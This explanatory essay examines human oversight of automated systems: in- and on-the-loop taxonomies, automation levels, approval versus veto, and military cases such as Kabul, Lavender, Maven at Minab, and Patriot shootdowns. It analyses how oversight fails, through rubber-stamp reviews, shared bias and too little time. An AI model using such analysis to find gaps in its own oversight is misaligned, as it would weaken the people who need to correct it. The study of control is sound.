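# Human oversight of automated systems, from drone strikes to spot checks

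## The positions a person can hold in an automated decision

Human oversight is any arrangement by which a person can approve, stop, limit, correct or check what an automated system does. These systems include software that marks essays or refuses loans, cars that brake on their own, weapons that fire at incoming rockets, and AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. Engineers were already writing about human oversight of remotely controlled underwater vehicles in the 1970s. The European Union's AI Act now requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

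An automated decision system takes in data about a case and produces a result that determines or helps determine what happens next. If the result is a recommendation, a person must still act on it, as when a judge receives a computed risk score and then chooses the sentence. If the result is a decision, it takes effect without further human action, as when a payment stops or a car brakes. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a bank that follows a credit score mechanically has in effect let the scoring software decide. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, cite the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

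### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for the person's position comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic that called for a ban on "killer robots", divides these weapons into three categories that were already common. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both by itself, but an operator can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input.

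Human Rights Watch counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. An operator with half a second to press a stop button, for example, is on the loop by design but cannot supervise the weapon in practice. Human Rights Watch also cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but thought that an override would achieve nothing if the operator merely rubber-stamped each engagement.

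The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" came to be used more loosely as they spread beyond weapons. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three traditions. In aviation the person is there to prevent unintended harm, in the weapons debate to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to give feedback that developers use for further training. Someone who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring program can therefore both be called a "human in the loop". Strictly, a person is in the loop when nothing happens until that person contributes, and on the loop when the system acts by default and the person can stop, change or correct it.

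### Ten levels, and the break between five and six

Engineers had an older way to describe the same ground, by degree. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles, with their mechanical arms and sensors, from a distance. The ten-level scale of automation goes back to that work, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave it its most cited form in 2000. In the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, the US Federal Aviation Administration gave the levels in roughly these words, here from least automation to most:

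1. The system offers no assistance.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out an action if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for that.
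10. It acts with no human intervention.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also divided a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out) and allowed each stage its own level of automation. A hospital could automate the reading of scans almost completely and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

The scale has lasted well as a checklist for designers but has been less successful at predicting how people will perform. In a reply to their fellow researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ frustratingly from what happens in real life.

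The numbering also obscures how the step from level 5 to level 6 differs in kind from the others, a difference that matters a good deal for oversight. If a control system proposes to shut a valve while the operator is away, the valve stays open at level 5 but shuts at level 6 when the countdown ends. The software is no more sophisticated at level 6, the screen may look nearly identical, and on most days the valve will shut at about the same time. Only the result of human inaction has changed. Baum and Laux describe the approval requirement as a gate and the veto window as a switch. The action cannot happen without the person up to level 5, but from level 6 it can, and the higher levels differ only in how much warning or information the person gets.

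Shipping organisations make the same distinction but give it contradictory names. An appendix to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) collects several of their schemes. The UK Marine Industries Alliance separates "Directed" vessels, which act only on command or with permission, from "Delegated" ones, which declare an intention and act on it unless the operator objects within a certain time. Bureau Veritas, a certification agency, uses "Human delegated" for a vessel whose decisions a person must confirm, which the UK scheme would call "Directed". The American Bureau of Shipping groups Sheridan's levels into four bands. It puts approval in the "Smart" band and reserves "human in the loop" for the next band up, which includes both systems that a person can veto and systems that act first and report afterwards, so the phrase does not guarantee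 anyone a say before the ship acts.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux base their taxonomy on the distinction between approval and veto. They define a person as in the loop if and only if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution, and they call this involvement constitutive. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but the person could prevent, modify or override them, or change the process itself. They call this involvement corrective. The test is whether the process would still produce decisions without the person.

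Under this test, a clerk who must sign every letter before it leaves the building is in the loop, even if the clerk signs without reading. A supervisor who watches letters go out and stops none of them is on the loop, but does not affect those letters. Baum and Laux add that the watching still matters because the supervisor would have stopped a defective letter. They reserve the term "human oversight" for people on the loop who have the preparation and the means to intervene, so the signing clerk would not count as an overseer. Mitchell and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. This broader definition makes it easier to compare approvals with audits and appeals, though it leaves open whether any of them works.

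Correction can come at three times. It is synchronous if the person can still change the particular decision before it takes effect. This covers both an operator at a live dashboard and an official who reviews a batch of decisions on Thursday that will go out on Friday. Correction is asynchronous if someone reads the logs or audits the system after the decisions have taken effect, and then adjusts the system to improve future decisions. It is anticipatory if a person sets constraints or limits of authority beforehand and the system then runs within them with nobody watching. Because every design choice constrains a machine in some way, Baum and Laux count correction as anticipatory only if the person sets limits for a particular use of a live system and can revise them after seeing how it behaves.

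Appeals fit this scheme badly. An official who reinstates a benefit after a complaint acts too late for synchronous correction. But the official changes one past decision, while asynchronous correction in Baum and Laux's sense is aimed at future ones. One could treat the appeal as a new decision process with the official in the loop. That would clarify who was necessary to which process, but not how much a later correction can repair the harm to a claimant who has gone without the money in the meantime.

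Their example is a car. It needs the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It chooses routes around traffic automatically, but the driver can override them, so the driver is on the loop, synchronously, for routing. In an emergency it brakes without confirmation and too fast for anyone to intervene. But if the driver can adjust how sensitive the braking is or at what distance it triggers, perhaps within a range fixed by law, the driver exercises anticipatory correction over the braking. The driver can therefore hold three positions at once, each for a different function, so a regulator would learn very little from a description of the whole car as "human in the loop" or "human on the loop".

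How much a person can change is a separate question from whether the person is necessary. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) addresses it using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. This is a computer that can pause to query an outside source, here a person. The paper distinguishes set-ups by what the person's answers can do. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the machine continue or stop it. In "endpoint action", the person answers one real question at the end, and the answer becomes the output. In "involved interaction", the person answers more than one such question, often with no limit fixed in advance, and the answers shape the result along the way. For example, a route planner could offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the destination, timing and stops with the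 driver from the start.

The two classifications differ on the single route. Chiodo and colleagues class it as monitoring, which they associate with being on the loop, because the driver contributes nothing to the content of the plan. Baum and Laux place the driver in the loop if the car cannot leave without the driver's approval. Baum and Laux's test better distinguishes approval from veto, because it identifies what happens when the person is absent, distracted or overloaded. Chiodo and colleagues' classification reflects how much the position demands of a person who is present. A driver only needs to recognise an error to reject a bad route, but must be able to plan a route to correct it.

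### What the choice of form depends on

The stakes of a decision depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how much of that harm could be undone. If a wrong decision does harm L, and later correction can undo a share r of it, then (1 − r)L is the harm that no audit or appeal can recover. A shop that wrongly refuses a refund does little harm, and can undo nearly all of it by paying a week later. A missile that hits the wrong house does enormous harm, almost none of which can be undone. Large irreversible harm is a reason to have a person review the decision before it takes effect. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA advised designers to go no further than level 4, at which the system offers a single suggestion. When r is high, checking a decision afterwards leaves much less permanent harm.

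That reasoning may not hold when time is short. A crash is severe and irreversible, which seems to call for approval, but a driver cannot approve emergency braking before the collision. Requiring approval can itself cause harm if nobody responds in time. Not acting is usually safe when the system proposes a lane change, but it results in a crash when the car needs to brake, which people tend to overlook. When a decision must be made within seconds, people have to exercise oversight beforehand by setting limits or afterward by reviewing what the system did.

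The volume of decisions affects the cost of review, c, which is mostly somebody's time. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a careful review of each takes two minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 333 hours a day, or some 42 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing one in a hundred would take one person a little over three hours. AI agents make the problem worse because a single task can contain many small actions, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents generate these faster than users can meaningfully review them.

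The last consideration is how rare errors are. A more accurate machine can be harder to supervise, because the reviewer has to stay alert for longer between errors. If one case in 1,000 is wrong and a reviewer sees 100 cases a day, an error turns up on average once every ten working days, after hundreds of sound cases. The US National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) already described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The FAA warned that attention can decline steadily during monitoring, in experts as well as novices, because watching takes a great deal of mental effort, not because there is too little stimulation. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, also makes supervision harder.

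An alarm that points the reviewer to suspicious cases helps less than it seems to. Suppose one case in 10,000 is faulty, and the alarm catches 99 percent of faulty cases but also goes off in 1 percent of sound ones. It will produce about a hundred false alarms for every true one. The FAA noted that even a very sensitive warning system has this problem when the event is rare, and that users who get too many false alarms begin to ignore the alarms or switch them off.

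Most of the oversight that organisations use takes one of six forms. Prior approval is constitutive. A veto is synchronous correction, limits set in advance are anticipatory, and a spot check that leads to changes in the system is asynchronous. Review on request is the appeal. Referral is a mixture. The process as a whole runs without a person, because clear cases go straight through, but a person is in the loop for each case the system refers.

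| Form | When the person acts | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Before each action | The action does not happen | A driver confirms a lane change |
| Veto | Between the system's choice and its effect, or while the action is under way | The action goes ahead | An operator objects to a manoeuvre that an unmanned ship has declared |
| Limits set in advance | Before the system runs | The system runs within the existing limits | A driver adjusts the distance at which automatic braking triggers |
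| Referral | When the system passes on a case it cannot settle reliably | The referred case waits; the clear cases go through | A caseworker takes the benefit claims that software could not classify |
| Spot check | After decisions take effect, on a sample | The decisions stand and any fault in the system persists | An examiner re-marks one in a hundred machine-marked essays |
| Review on request | After someone affected complains or appeals | The decision stands | A bank employee looks again at a loan that software refused |

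## Human approval before a lethal strike

A lethal strike is the clearest case for prior approval because its harm is so severe and final. For planned strikes, armed forces have generally required several people to examine a proposed target in turn and a commander to approve it before anyone fires. Strikes approved this way have still killed many civilians. In 2026 the US military also began to describe, in its doctrine, systems that would act without waiting for a person.

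### From nomination to assessment

US forces call the steps that lead to a strike the "kill chain". These steps may take days for a planned strike, or minutes for a strike on a target that has just appeared. A Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), lists the people who have traditionally taken part: intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (staff who develop targets and match weapons to them), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. A strike by a remotely piloted drone goes roughly as follows.

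An analyst nominates a target, which may be a person, a vehicle or a building, and explains how hitting it would serve the operation. Software now does much of the gathering and sorting of information. The US military's main tool is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs. Staff use it to view possible targets and coordinate operations against them. People judge whether a target matters, though they often start from what a database records about it.

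Someone must then identify the target by confirming that the object on the screen is the one the analyst nominated and that it is lawful to attack. Image-recognition software can mark vehicles and people in drone video and follow a car through traffic. It is much harder to tell what the people are doing, because from several kilometres up, a man loading water containers into a car looks much like a man loading explosives.

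Next, staff estimate civilian harm. For a given warhead, fuse and angle of attack, software can compute how far blast and fragments will reach, lay the result over a map of nearby buildings, and combine it with assumptions about how many people are inside at that hour. Staff judge whether those assumptions fit current conditions at the site, and may propose a smaller weapon or a later time. If the database wrongly lists a school as a barracks, the estimate of civilian harm may be zero.

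A military lawyer advises on whether the strike would be legal. Under international humanitarian law, attackers' main duties are to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, according to the Turkish outlet Anews in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Software can compare the target's coordinates with a list of protected sites such as hospitals. But it cannot determine whether a strike is proportionate, because the law gives no formula for weighing military advantage against civilian lives.

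The commander decides whether to strike, and the lawyer only advises. The commander's required rank depends on the rules of engagement and often on how many civilian deaths the staff expect. The commander usually sees an on-screen summary of the target's identification, the estimate of civilian deaths, the legal advice and the proposed weapon. This approval is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the strike does not go ahead if the commander says nothing.

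The drone's pilot and sensor operator then check that the scene still matches what the commander approved, and fire. If the missile is laser-guided, the sensor operator keeps the beam on the target during the few seconds of flight, and can sometimes abort the strike by steering the missile onto empty ground if a child runs into view. By contrast, a ship's crew that fires a Tomahawk cruise missile at coordinates hundreds of kilometres away normally has no live view of the target.

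After a strike, software can compare before-and-after images, but human analysts must judge whether the weapon hit the intended target and who died. They often have only the same aerial view that misled their colleagues.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the US evacuation of Afghanistan, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans. US forces expected another attack, and intelligence reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Three days later, drone crews followed such a car for about eight hours and watched its driver load containers into it. Their commanders concluded that he was preparing a bomb and approved a strike. The missile killed ten civilians: the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

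Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, led the official review and presented his findings that November. He found no violation of the law of war and called the strike an honest mistake. He attributed it to execution errors combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The video showed a child in the target area about two minutes before launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time, but that someone looking for civilians could have seen the child.

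People had made every judgment, with hours of video to work with, and Said did not blame automated target selection. The case is therefore a useful baseline for what human approval can achieve without AI.

The Kabul strike also shows why a long chain of approvals may protect civilians less than its length suggests. Suppose five people review a target and each notices half of the errors. If they notice errors independently, the chance that all five miss a given error is (1 − 0.5)⁵, or about 3 percent. But if the last four accept the first person's belief about the target and interpret everything in that light, the chance stays close to 50 percent. In Kabul, the reviewers shared a belief about the car and saw ordinary errands as confirmation of it.

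Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, including a person or team assigned to challenge the strike cell's conclusions. He also recommended better information sharing and a review of how crews check for civilians before a strike. The Biden administration also added staff across the Pentagon to prevent civilian harm.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

A review can also fail because it is too short. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system the Israeli army had used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers he interviewed, Lavender used data about Gaza's residents to rate how likely each was to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

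Several of the officers said that human approval had become a formality for lower-ranking suspects. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers also said that the army had manually checked a sample and knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the conditions of international law and the army's own directives.

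The army's statement and the officers' account conflict on what the system did, and no outside body has published records that would show which is right. Their descriptions of the procedure could both be partly true, because written rules may require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. The officers had first-hand knowledge, but readers cannot check who they were or how typical their units were.

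If the officers' figures are right, the approval did very little. An error rate of 10 percent among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked, though the army did not necessarily strike everyone on the list. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but it would miss every wrongly marked man, the most likely kind of error.

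### Maven and the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran, missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once been part of it. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound by 2017, and that by 2018 the school had painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Zee News reports in *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as a US Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess.

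The physical evidence therefore points strongly to the United States. Within days, two US officials told Reuters that military investigators thought US forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. But the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

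The public evidence about the cause is weaker and comes mostly from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished investigation to Bloomberg. News outlets in several countries have repeated their account, which makes it look better corroborated than it is. According to the officials, the Pentagon's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. They said staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

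The officials also described a rush. The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Some Central Command personnel expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why.

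A Palantir spokesperson said that no evidence tied the company's software to the error, and that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government had primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to rely on such tools in ways the contracts do not describe.

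If the officials are right, the school was already mislabeled as a base in the data Maven used, and the software helped people act on that error faster. "AI bombed a school" would then be a poor description of the case. The software may still have contributed by giving reviewers a reason to think that a person or a system had already checked the site. The public account does not show how much this mattered, because it leaves out what Maven displayed about the site and how long each reviewer spent on it.

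The most telling detail in the investigation is a failure to share information, which had little to do with AI. In 2019, seven years before the strike, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and logged remarks about it in a system with no connection to the database that informs targeting. The information never reached the people who had to approve the target.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of another check, the Pentagon's civilian-harm units. Several teams shrank by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. According to the officials, no member of these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them. Such a review was not mandatory and might not have revealed the school. But these teams map where civilians are, which is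 more likely to reveal a school than rechecking the same target file.

A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September 2026. It found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure went beyond negligence. The Hindustan Times, in *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof at a trial, and the report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

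Reports also differ on the death toll. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said in March that the strike had killed 150 students, which Reuters could not confirm. Iranian officials gave totals between 168 and 180, according to Fox News's *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), which also quoted an Iranian-American journalist who doubted the figures. The US government had not confirmed any number at that point.

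The Pentagon's findings could resolve some of this. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still under way. The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. It does not appear to have come out by early December.

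Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for facts that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said that it had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts also want software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and pass any discrepancy to a person. A public map is unlikely to contain the same mistake as an old military database, so this check could catch errors that additional approvers relying on that database might miss.

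### "Appropriate" judgment and "meaningful" control

Unlike Maven, which helps people choose targets, some weapons can select targets on their own. The main US rule for these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. They must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, and most must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding.

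The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. In a paper for the UN weapons talks in 2018, the US government explained that "appropriate" was a flexible term, and that the right level of judgment could differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. A commander might exercise that judgment when deciding where, when and why to use the weapon, and then leave the choice of individual targets to the machine. A missile defence system that fires at incoming rockets may have to work this way, because nobody could approve each interception in time.

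Many campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organisation Article 36 introduced to the debate in 2013. In a 2016 briefing for the organisation, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that such control would involve predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and users with accurate information about the target area and what the weapon will do there. It would also involve timely human judgment, a chance to intervene, and someone to hold accountable.

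Neither standard is the same as requiring approval of each strike. An officer who approves each target after 20 seconds with the file is in the loop in the strict sense, but has too little information for meaningful control. When a commander sends a weapon into a small, empty stretch of sea for ten minutes to attack warships, nobody approves the individual target, yet the commander may know very well what the weapon will hit.

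In practice, the phrases differ in who decides whether a weapon meets the standard. "Appropriate" leaves this largely to the Pentagon, which can adjust the required level to the mission. "Meaningful" sets a minimum that critics could hold a government to, although states would still have to agree on how much information and time it requires. Campaigners also defend "meaningful" with arguments about responsibility and human dignity, which would apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than people do.

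### The 2026 doctrine and the defence bill

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures US forces use to decide what to fire at. The Pentagon did not announce the revision publicly, but Bloomberg obtained the text and described it in an article that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may also require "completely autonomous systems".

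On the ten-level scale, this would be a move from approval at level 5 to a veto at level 6, or beyond. However, the quoted phrases do not specify which actions the AI would initiate. Letting software start a search for a missile launcher while an analyst watches would be a much smaller change than letting it start an attack on one.

The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines without supplying them, and keeps commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human was "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. That can be true of current practice even as the doctrine prepares for something else. The word "critical" is also open to interpretation, much like "appropriate."

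The Pentagon has also fallen out with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over autonomous weapons. The military has used Anthropic's AI tools on classified networks and in the Iran operations. The company insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may still have replaced the old text, since it revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public.

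Congress has meanwhile considered writing some of the rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, that kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added more specific requirements. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the main requirements include that systems would have to allow human operators to supervise them and have ways to intervene or end an action. Systems would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection.

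These would mostly make a veto workable and help later investigations. The draft would not require anyone to approve each strike, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The records could help investigators a great deal after an incident like Minab by showing what reviewers saw. The committee also wanted a repository of failures and near misses. It assigned reliability checks to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

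In early December, it was still unclear how much of this would become law. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its own version, with a programme for reporting AI incidents, on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate bill. Both drafts contained provisions to force the release of the Minab report. In *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, Richman (2026) reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune said on 3 December that negotiations were continuing and the text might come out that weekend. The open dispute Richman describes was over money for the Iran war, so the autonomy rules may survive, or they may just have attracted less attention.

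### The weapons treaty talks

Whatever Congress decides will bind only the United States. The main international forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members had discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade before their review conference in Geneva in November 2026. By then, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding.

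The conference ended on 21 November without settling that either. States gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A binding protocol remains possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

Khaama Press reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Around 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. The News International reported in *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) that Russian objections over procedure also led to the cancellation of several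 formal meetings that week.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant achievement" because states had at least agreed to draft something. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. It pointed out that the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee where no single state has a veto, 163 states had backed negotiations on an instrument.

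Even a strong treaty might not have covered the cases in this section, because the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. In Kabul, people carried out every step. At Minab, on the available evidence, people reviewed the target and launched the missiles, and Lavender's critics and defenders agree that an officer signed off. A government could comply with a ban on autonomous weapons and still give its officers 20 seconds per target. In September 2026, witnesses warned the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI informs, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

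### Nuclear launch

States have been much more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to it. In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's draft would turn the American promise into law by banning the use of autonomous systems and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

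One military argument against requiring human approval is that a missile can cross between continents in about half an hour, so a leader who waits for certainty might lose the means to respond. Fearing this, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if an attack had killed the leadership. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes how Perimeter's designers considered a fully automatic version but left the final step to a few officers in a bunker.

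A false alarm in 1983 shows what such officers can contribute. A Soviet satellite system reported five incoming US missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false, partly because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles. The satellites had probably picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov could catch the error because he knew something that the warning system did not take into account. The reviewers in Kabul and at Central Command seem to have lacked such knowledge or failed to use it.

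Promises of human control over launch also don't cover earlier steps such as targeting. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill in June 2026 that would ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee's draft contains no such ban. Software could therefore still shape the options presented to the person who decides, as Maven reportedly did before the Minab strike.

In the United States, the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Further down the chain of command, the two-person rule applies. No one may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical controls, and each of the two people present must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. In an underground control centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers separately check that a launch order is authentic. They must then turn their keys together, at switches too far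 apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second centre must send the same command before the missiles will launch, so four officers take part.

This arrangement protects very well against a rogue or mistaken officer. If each officer independently had a one in 1,000 chance of trying to launch without orders, the chance that both would try would be one in a million. But the arrangement offers almost no protection against a genuine order that is a terrible mistake, because the officers check only whether the order is authentic. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for Air Force missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

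## Systems that act unless a person stops them

Officers in a missile control centre can prevent a launch by doing nothing. When a system acts unless a person stops it, the power to veto protects people only if someone decides to object and does so before the system acts, which depends partly on how long they have.

### The time budget

Let T be the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which an intervention would still help. Within T, a person has to notice that something is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act. The command then has to reach the machine. The veto can work only if

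t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(signal) < T

Suppose a warship's radar detects a missile 10 kilometres away, flying at 700 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound. It will arrive in 10,000 / 700, or about 14 seconds. Suppose the operator takes 3 seconds to notice the new track, 5 to identify it, 2 to decide and 1 to press a button, and the system takes 1 second to respond. The total is 12 seconds, which seems to leave about 2.

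But the ship's interceptor needs time to fly. To meet the missile 3 kilometres out, it has to be there after 10 seconds. At an average of 1,000 metres per second, the flight takes 3 seconds, so the interceptor must launch by the seventh second. An operator who needs 12 seconds to object is too late to prevent the launch or to abort the interceptor in flight. If the ship required approval instead, the same operator would leave it undefended. That is the case for a veto, but in this engagement the veto has the same effect as having no operator.

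Real crews may need longer than 12 seconds. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give rough times for the Patriot air defence system: 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 for officers to verify and identify the target, and 20 to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor. These add up to 50 to 100 seconds, in which a missile travelling at 700 metres per second covers 35 to 70 kilometres. Identification, the step at which a person could catch a mistake, has the widest range.

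### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

*Patriot Wars* (2017), by the Army psychologist John Hawley, describes two modes of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator halts it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for semi-automatic operation.

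US Patriot units fired on eleven targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three aircrew died.

The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew operating the system seemed to be under attack, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. This kind of error gives a crew a reason to shoot and also makes them think they have less time to decide. They could have watched an aircraft for a while, but an incoming missile seemed to require an immediate response.

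After that shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. As an improvised safeguard, they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The director did not remember, or perhaps did not know, that the system would then fire by default. The batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

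An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted, because the crews had followed their training and the evidence looked sufficient only in hindsight.

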